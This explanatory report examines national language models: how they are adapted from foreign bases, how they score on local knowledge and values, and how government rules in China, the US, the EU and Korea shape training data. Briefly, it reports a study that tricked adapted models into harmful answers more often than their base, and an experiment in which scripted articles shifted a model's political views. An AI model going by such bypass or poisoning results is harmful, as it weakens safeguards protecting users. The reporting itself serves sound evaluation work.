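Other projects also build on foreign models. *Latxa* (2024) adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Basque with 4.3 million documents (4.2 billion tokens) and published the corpus. In India, the research group AI4Bharat made the Hindi model Airavata from another Indian model that was based on Llama 2. Gordon (2026) reports in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that the Saudi company Humain released an Arabic model in September 2026 built by the Chinese developer MiniMax. Latam-GPT, from Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, covers a whole region, and *Language, Language Models, and What We're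 Talking About* (2026) lists it as trained on Latin American data.

### Local knowledge

Chae and colleagues tested ten models in six languages. For each language, they took 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams, and gave them to every model five times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one national model per language and two American models.

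| Language | National model | Score | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 45.9 | 81.7 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 81.9 | 98.1 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 37.9 | 87.6 |
| Thai | Typhoon | 45.8 | 47.1 | 72.7 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 | 61.4 | 62.4 | 95.1 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o, and its score may be inflated. The Chinese questions came from a public test that Alibaba uses in its own evaluations, and Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model scored exactly the same as its 72-billion-parameter model.

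GPT-4o is a hard standard for an 8-billion-parameter model. Llama 3 8B is a fairer comparison for Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3, because their developers started from it and trained it further on Thai and Nordic text. Both scored lower than Llama, by about three questions in Thai and one in Norwegian. The further training apparently did not improve local knowledge, even though Typhoon's developers had compiled the Thai questions. The Norwegian result is weaker evidence, because Nordic-Llama3 comes from Sweden.

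HyperClovaX is better evidence for the value of national models. Its developer, the Korean company Naver, trained it mainly on Korean text, and in Korean it scored at least 14 points higher than the large French and Chinese models. All these models are now old. GPT-4o's successors are probably more accurate about Korea than it was, but Naver's newer models may have improved too.

Developers' own tests also give mixed results. On the Apertus team's questions about Switzerland, the finished 70-billion-parameter model scored 67.2%, below Llama 3.3 70B at 74.3% and the much smaller Gemma 3 27B at 71.0%. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 63.1%, above its closest rivals, Llama at 60.0% and Qwen at 60.7%. Latxa beat GPT-4 Turbo in Basque language exams but did worse on questions that required more knowledge. A model can therefore become good at a language without learning much about the place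 where people speak it.

On AI Singapore's own test suite, the smaller SEA-LION model's average score rose from 46.1 to 51.6, and the larger model's rose from 49.3 to 63.4. The suite mixes language skills, reasoning and cultural questions. The larger model improved more although its pretraining added less than a quarter as much text, so its size or post-training may explain more of the gain than the regional text does.

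### Local values

Few independent tests of national models cover values. Chae and colleagues tested manners, taboos and traditions, which are close to values. They asked 15 native speakers to rate answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. In Korean, HyperClovaX scored 4.3 for fit with the country's norms and GPT-4o scored 4.8. In Thai, Typhoon scored 3.0, Llama 3 8B scored 3.5 and GPT-4o scored 4.0.

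The Korean model did score higher at continuing a passage from a Korean novel, 4.7 to 4.3. But with only two or three raters per language, one extra point from one rater could produce that lead.

Tests of values themselves are no more encouraging. The regional models that Yao and colleagues tested fell short of a random sample of local people, and the Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested leaned American. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares eight models with countries' scores on several cultural dimensions and reports a similar result. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, differed from the United States by a total of 52 points, and GPT-5 by 87. However, the same method placed Meta's Llama 3.1 closest to Iran, which casts doubt on what it measures.

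Training a model only on text in the national language doesn't guarantee that it will reflect local values. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained only on Arabic still showed Western biases. One possible reason is that Arabic web pages contain a lot of translated text and often cover Western subjects.

The Apertus team tried to instil Swiss values during post-training. They wrote a charter of 11 articles that draws on constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus, then surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. Among respondents who had an opinion, an average of 97.3% agreed with each article. But the articles cover matters such as clear answers, courtesy and the prevention of harm, which people in most countries would probably endorse. The team surveyed nobody outside Switzerland, so the result can't show that the charter captures anything specifically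 Swiss.

### What a national model inherits

A developer who adapts a foreign model starts with its assumptions as well as its skills. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and the Basque corpus used to adapt it into Latxa was about a five-hundredth of that size. A small amount of text can still have a large effect on a subject it addresses directly. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, 6,400 scripted articles were enough to make Llama 2's answers more favourable to the Chinese government. Basque newspapers could change what a model writes about Basque politics but leave its assumptions about contracts or medical care unchanged.

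SEA-LION version 4.8 inherited its tokenizer from Nemotron. AI Singapore found that this tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. A billion tokens of Khmer therefore contain about a fifth as much text, and the model learns less from the same number of tokens. The team concludes that more data can't fully make up for a poor tokenizer. They kept Nemotron's because replacing it would also have required changing the parts of the model that read and produce tokens.

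Switching base models can also undo earlier work. Version 4 had learned from Filipino text, but version 4.8 started over from Nemotron, and its added pretraining text contained no Filipino. Any improvement in Filipino during that stage must come from what the model learned in other languages.

Adaptation can also weaken safeguards a developer would want to keep. Chae and colleagues tried to trick models into giving harmful answers, such as advice on committing crimes. They succeeded in 15.6% of attempts with Llama 3 8B and two to three times as often with Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3. These two models lost some of Llama's protection without gaining measurable local knowledge.

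A base model's political positions can also remain after developers adapt it. Colville gives the example of a Californian model that was built on a DeepSeek model and still described Taiwan as Chinese territory. The same could happen to any national model with a Chinese base, and a base from an American company could pass on different assumptions.

Training a model from scratch doesn't fully keep out other models' opinions. For Apertus's preference training, the Swiss team used answers from five Llama and Qwen models as well as from Apertus itself. A scoring model based on Llama rated the answers to ordinary questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B identified the ideologically controversial questions and evaluated the answers to them against the Swiss charter. The team also removed names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" from the example answers used in instruction tuning, but this wouldn't remove another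 model's opinions.

None of these projects measured how many of the base model's values remained after adaptation. SEA-LION would be good for testing this because AI Singapore publishes both the base and the finished versions.

### Building a model or supplying the text

In *Countries Don't Have to Build Their Own AI*, Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, argues that most countries don't need their own models. Bhatti attributes the American dominance of training data to economics rather than malice, and says governments should fill the gap by digitising their countries' languages and cultures, then organising and licensing the material so that any developer can use it. Bhatti points to Japan as an example to follow, since it has digitised its cultural heritage for both domestic and foreign AI projects.

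The test results support this argument on local knowledge. If a general model knows more about Thailand than a small Thai one, adding more Thai text to general models would probably help more Thai users. Some communities already work this way. *The #Somos600M Project* (2024) collected open instruction data from Latin America, the Caribbean and Spain, and invited organisations with more computing power to train models on it.

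But a government that supplies text can't control how it is used. A foreign developer can filter it out, give it very little weight in the training mixture or override its effect in post-training. Bhatti also cites Te Hiku Media, but the example fits the argument poorly because the Māori broadcaster built its own speech recognition model and kept control of its data.

Supporters of national models are often more concerned with dependence than with culture. Pak-Sun Ting, whose company Votee AI makes a Cantonese model in Hong Kong, told Gordon that nobody wants to depend on a supplier "who can turn it off". According to Gordon, European governments mostly want to keep personal data at home, while many in Asia and the Middle East want a domestic industry. Xu and colleagues compare language models to infrastructure and offer Apertus as an alternative to depending on a few providers.

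Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, some of whom worked on SEA-LION or Apertus, describe a range of options between buying and building:

- **Renting access** to a company's model is quick, but the government's data leaves its own network and the supplier controls availability.
- **Connecting a purchased model to a national archive** lets it answer from local documents without any training.
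- **Adapting an open model** gives the government control of the finished version, though it often can't find out what the original developer used for training.
- **Training from scratch** gives the most control at by far the highest cost.

A government that fears being cut off doesn't need to train a model from scratch for that reason alone, because it can download an open model, run it on its own computers, and keep using that version even if the developer stops releasing new ones. Adapting an open model can also be cheap. Ting puts the cost of training Votee's model at about $250,000. Control over values is a better reason to build, because a government or university that runs the post-training can publish its principles and change them. Only a project that also chooses the pretraining text can decide which of the country's viewpoints the model learns from the start, and the Apertus team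 chose not to do so.

A country can build its own model and also share its data with foreign developers. The Apertus team published the Swiss and Romansh collections that it left out of pretraining, so developers elsewhere can use them. Lu and colleagues warn that publishing training data gives away a national model's unique advantage. That is a sensible concern for a company selling a product, but a government that wants its citizens' views in every model has reason to publish the data.

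### Who speaks for the nation

Whichever route a government takes, someone has to decide which text represents the country. Minority languages are a useful test because a careless choice would hurt their speakers most. The corpus of *SwissBERT* (2023), an earlier Swiss language model, contains 21.6 million news articles. The table compares the corpus's mix of languages with the approximate share of residents who name each national language as a main language.

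| Language | Articles | Share of articles | Share of residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 17,832,421 | 82.6% | 62% |
| French | 3,681,679 | 17.0% | 23% |
| Italian | 48,238 | 0.2% | 8% |
| Romansh | 32,750 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Italian speakers fare worst relative to their numbers. A developer could easily add text from Italy, which would improve the model's Italian but teach it little about what people in Ticino, Switzerland's Italian-speaking canton, think of Swiss politics.

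Apertus handles Romansh, a language with only about 60,000 speakers, better than general models do. Translating from standard Romansh into German, it scored 44.7 on a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 35.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. The team also collected Romansh text for pretraining but did not use it. This text came from laws, municipal notices, dictionaries, Wikipedia and a bilingual corpus. Of its 214 million tokens, 44% are in Rumantsch Grischun, a standard written form that linguists created in 1982, and only 3% in Sutsilvan, one of the five regional varieties.

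The Romansh data used in post-training contains even fewer opinions. Of the 46,923 examples, 96% are exercises in translating word lists or identifying a variety of Romansh. Only 139 are questions and answers translated by people. The model learns from this data how to handle the language but hardly anything about what its speakers believe.

It is also unclear who could consent on the speakers' behalf. The Swiss opt-out policy protects website owners, but a language belongs to everyone who uses it. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that some communities regard their language as their own property or as part of their land. It calls for developers to work with such communities before collecting text instead of treating language as raw material. A national ministry may be a poor substitute for the community,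 especially if the state once suppressed the language.

In many former colonies, the official language creates a further bias. Smart and colleagues note that governments, courts and schools often use English or French, which many citizens don't speak, so a corpus of official documents would mostly represent an educated elite. National borders also divide language communities. Britain and France split the Hausa between what are now Nigeria and Niger, and a national model for either country would leave out the writing of Hausa speakers in the other. A developer could combine text from both sides of the border, but would then have to decide which country's law, schools and government the model should assume when someone asks a question in Hausa.

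## Government rules and data programmes that shape which views are included

Governments also influence training text by regulating the companies that use it. China forbids certain content, the United States requires neutrality in the models its federal agencies buy, and the European Union requires developers to publish a summary of their training text.

| Rule | Whom it binds | In force |
|---|---|---|
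| China's interim measures | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Since 15 August 2023 |
| China's safety standard | The same companies, mainly through official reviews of their services | Since 1 November 2025 |
| US order and guidance | Federal agencies that buy language models | Order since July 2025, guidance from December 2025 to December 2027 unless extended |
| US contract clause | Companies supplying language models under General Services Administration contracts | Since 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow |
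| EU training summary | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

### China: forbidden content

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", a set of twelve that the Communist Party promotes, such as patriotism and harmony. They ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. They also require developers to prevent discrimination, including by ethnicity, faith and nationality, when selecting training data.

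China's measures on generative AI require developers to use training data from "lawful sources" and to work to increase its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". The measures define none of these terms. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* interprets "lawful sources" as excluding anything the authorities censor. But the phrase appears beside rules on copyright and personal data, so it may mainly concern how a company obtained its text.

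A later standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is much more specific. It lists 29 kinds of "illegal and unhealthy information" that developers must keep out of training data. Eight, including separatism and harm to the national image, count as violations of socialist values. The others include discrimination, defamation and copyright infringement. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the official filing process for services that could influence public opinion, so companies that need to file have good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft it.

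Developers check their data in several steps:

1. Before collecting text from a source, they examine a random sample. If more than 5% of it is illegal or unhealthy, they may not collect from that source.
2. After collecting the text, they take another sample and apply the same limit.
3. They filter all the remaining text with keywords, classifiers or human checks.
4. In the final assessment, people check at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must pass.

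Assessors verify the first two steps by reviewing at least 10% of the company's own records. The rules on sources set no sample size, although a small sample makes the test against the 5% limit unreliable. If a company examined 100 pages, a source with 6% forbidden content would pass about 44% of the time, and one with 4% would fail about 21% of the time.

To meet the standard's "diversity" requirement, developers need several sources for each language and each type of data, but the sources don't have to disagree, so five newspapers that print the same government script would be enough. Developers don't have to use foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, but if they do, they must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), an early draft from the national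 cybersecurity standards committee, required developers to include more foreign-language text, according to its translators.

Models must also pass a test in which at least 90% of sampled answers avoid all the listed risks. Companies must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't comply by making its model refuse every question about China.

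Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes how three Chinese chatbots answered more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. All three praised China's system as a "whole-process people's democracy", and none gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010. When the testers asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, it began to write Liu's name, and then the whole answer disappeared. Because the system could produce the name, this suggests a filter on the output, which is another way to comply with the rules besides removing text from the training corpus.

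The interim measures cover only services offered in mainland China, but the restrictions seem to reach foreign users too. The testers had set their accounts to New York, and questions in English, French and Japanese produced nearly the same answers as questions in Chinese. It is less clear how strictly officials apply the rules on training data. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the more stringent measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

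### United States: neutrality in federal purchases

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of 23 July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

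The order names only one "ideological dogma", diversity, equity and inclusion, under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Like DeepSeek's stated filter against regional values, the order gives only views its drafters oppose as examples of bias, so officials may overlook bias in views they share.

The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else. It also lets them meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt (its standing instructions) and evaluation results. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), by the director of the White House budget office, sets out the details. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, resources for users and a way to report biased answers. These documents need not list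 the countries or languages the training text came from.

Agencies can also choose to ask which parts of training took place abroad and in which country, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. An honest answer to the last question would reveal changes made to satisfy the Chinese standard. Agencies can request test results in several languages too, which could expose gaps like the one Waight and colleagues found between Chinese and English answers. But much of this evidence comes from the sellers, and Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting them evaluate themselves.

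The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, then drafted a standard contract clause. The first draft, from March 2026, repeated the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and required contractors to use only American AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft dropped that reference and replaced the ban on foreign systems with a preference for American ones, but kept the neutrality principle. A coalition that included EPIC, a privacy group, objected that neutrality was undefined, technically infeasible and open to political misuse.

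The final version mostly drops the neutrality wording. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design and train models that prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that people could interpret "ideological content" very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for political misuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a company.

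### European Union: disclosure of sources

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model, including open models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers pretraining and post-training data, but developers don't have to disclose the pages a model finds by searching while it answers. The required detail depends on the type of source:

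- **Public datasets**: developers must name the large ones.
- **Scraped websites**: developers must name the top 10% of domains by amount of text. Smaller companies can name the top 5% or the top 1,000.
- **Licensed text**: developers need to disclose only limited information.
- **Other private datasets**: developers must name those that are publicly known and describe the rest in general terms.
- **Text written by AI**: developers must name the models that produced it if those models are on the market.

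The last requirement could help explain why Chinese models often give American answers in value surveys. If a Chinese developer offers a model in Europe that was trained on an American model's output, the developer should disclose this in the summary.

The Commission mentions cultural diversity as one of its aims. A company that builds a product on someone else's model could use the summary to look for gaps in the training data and try to correct them. But developers don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of text only within three broad ranges. So a reader could, for example, count the Portuguese and Brazilian domain endings in the list of websites, but couldn't find out how much text each country supplied.

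In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI models, could not yet impose penalties. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Older models have until August 2027 to comply.

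### Two accounts of one clash

Suppose A's and B's navies exchange fire near the disputed island, and a corpus contains 1,000 pages about the incident. In 800 of them, A's outlets report that B's ships fired first. In the other 200, B's outlets report that A's ships did. If nothing else influences the model, it gives A's account a probability of about 0.8. The table shows how each kind of rule would change this.

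| Rule | Pages with A's account | Pages with B's account | Base model's probability for A's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 800 | 200 | 0.80 |
| A forbids B's account | 800 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B forbids A's account | 0 | 200 | 0.00 |
| Neutrality | 800 | 200 | 0.80 |
| Disclosure | 800 | 200 | 0.80 |

The ban can also remove text unrelated to the clash. Suppose A copies the Chinese standard and treats B's account as harmful to A's national image. Half of B's 200 pages come from a news site with 10,000 pages. They make up 1% of the site, which is below the 5% limit, so the filter removes only those 100 pages. The other half come from a maritime newspaper with 1,000 pages. They make up 10% of the paper, so the developer has to exclude all of it, including 900 pages about shipping and fishing.

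The ban would probably be less thorough in practice. The Chinese standard treats an open dataset as a single source, so the maritime newspaper could pass the source test as part of a much larger collection. The final assessment would also be unlikely to detect a failure to filter out B's account. All 200 pages make up 0.02% of a corpus of one million pages, and a corpus can pass the human check with up to 4% forbidden content. Tests of the model's answers could catch what the data checks miss, which gives companies a reason to rely on post-training and output filters.

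A neutrality rule doesn't require the developer to remove any pages, but it might discourage rebalancing. Showing the model B's pages four times gives both accounts equal weight, but an official could call this an intentional political judgment. Leaving the web's proportions alone looks more neutral, although it favours A. The developer's safest choice is therefore to keep the corpus as it is and use post-training to teach the model to describe both accounts and the uncertainty.

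If radar records show that A's ships fired first, the truth-seeking principle requires the model to report this, even though four-fifths of the pages contradict it. In this case the American rule would produce a better answer than either ban. But the result depends on who judges the answers. An official who believes A's account might classify B's as ideological content, and the rule would then work like a ban.

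Disclosure gives outsiders information they can act on, though it doesn't itself change the corpus or the probability. If B's news site is missing from the published list, its editors can ask why or offer their archive. But the maritime newspaper might be too small to appear on the list even if the developer used all of it. The list also wouldn't show that A's account appears four times as often as B's.

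### South Korea: control over cultural data

South Korea's approach concerns ownership and attribution more than political balance. Noh (2026), in *The Data We Don't See*, calls culture "soft infrastructure", meaning the data systems and rules that determine whether people can find a country's cultural works, credit their creators and pay for them. Korean pop music, for example, reaches much of its foreign audience through recommendation algorithms that foreign companies control. Noh argues that other countries could adopt Korea's model for governing cultural data, which rests partly on its AI Basic Act. The Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and directs the government to support the supply of training data. It doesn't prescribe which viewpoints the data should contain.

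Stronger rights for creators can still affect the balance of viewpoints. If B's publishers require payment and the developer refuses, the corpus loses all 200 pages with B's account, as it would under A's ban. If the developer pays, the pages stay and come with a reliable record of their origin.

Such records are often missing. Noh cites a Data Provenance Initiative audit of more than 1,800 datasets, which found licences miscategorised in over half of cases and important attribution information missing from more than 70% of datasets. These gaps also weaken disclosure rules and labelling by origin, because a developer can't pass on information that an earlier compiler discarded.

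### Datasets that governments share

Governments can also add to training corpora worldwide by giving text away. The 2023 measures already called for public platforms for training data in China, and the country now plans to supply developers abroad too. The National Data Administration has published a plan to make China a leading data supplier by the end of 2028, according to *China wants to shape what the World’s AI knows* (Pierson and Wang, New York Times, August 2026). The plan calls for high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields, such as science, manufacturing and driverless cars, and for sharing them worldwide. In July 2026, China also promised to share data with dozens of developing countries to help them build their own AI systems.

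Some datasets are already available. The largest, WanJuan, comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and covers subjects such as history, law, current events, medicine and literature. Its creators designed it to match "mainstream Chinese values". Developers anywhere can download it for free in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese.

The development case for free, government-funded datasets is that most AI systems learn mainly from English, and many countries cannot afford to collect and clean enough text in other languages. A Vietnamese university building a medical assistant could save months of work by starting with a free dataset. Better Chinese data could also correct mistakes. In 2023, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology reported that ChatGPT had described the retired basketball player Yao Ming as a woman and confused two classic Chinese novels.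 Text about Chinese sport and literature would help correct such errors, whichever government paid for it.

The same researchers complained that ChatGPT "would not evade or refuse to answer political questions about China". They were asking for less information, which the accuracy argument doesn't support. Colville told Pierson and Wang that exporting data gives authoritarian states more power over a chatbot's values. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, sees the programme as a way to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, which would benefit Chinese companies and increase the government's influence.

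Most of the planned subjects have little to do with politics, so the concern applies mainly to collections that include history and news. In those collections, even a small share of official text could matter. Waight and colleagues shifted Llama 2's answers with 6,400 scripted articles, which would make up only 0.64% of a dataset of one million documents. The articles would probably have less effect if a developer mixed them into a much larger corpus from the start.

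Developers who download WanJuan know where it comes from, but state articles copied onto ordinary websites are hard to recognise. Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the study on state media, told Pierson and Wang that AI "disconnects the messenger from the message". Developers could restore part of that connection by labelling every WanJuan document with the name of the dataset and, where possible, the original publisher. The EU summary would also show whether a model used any large public dataset, but only for models offered in Europe. A government that adopts WanJuan for a domestic model could publish the same information voluntarily. It could also train one small model with the dataset and one without it, then compare their answers about China before deciding which parts of the dataset to keep.
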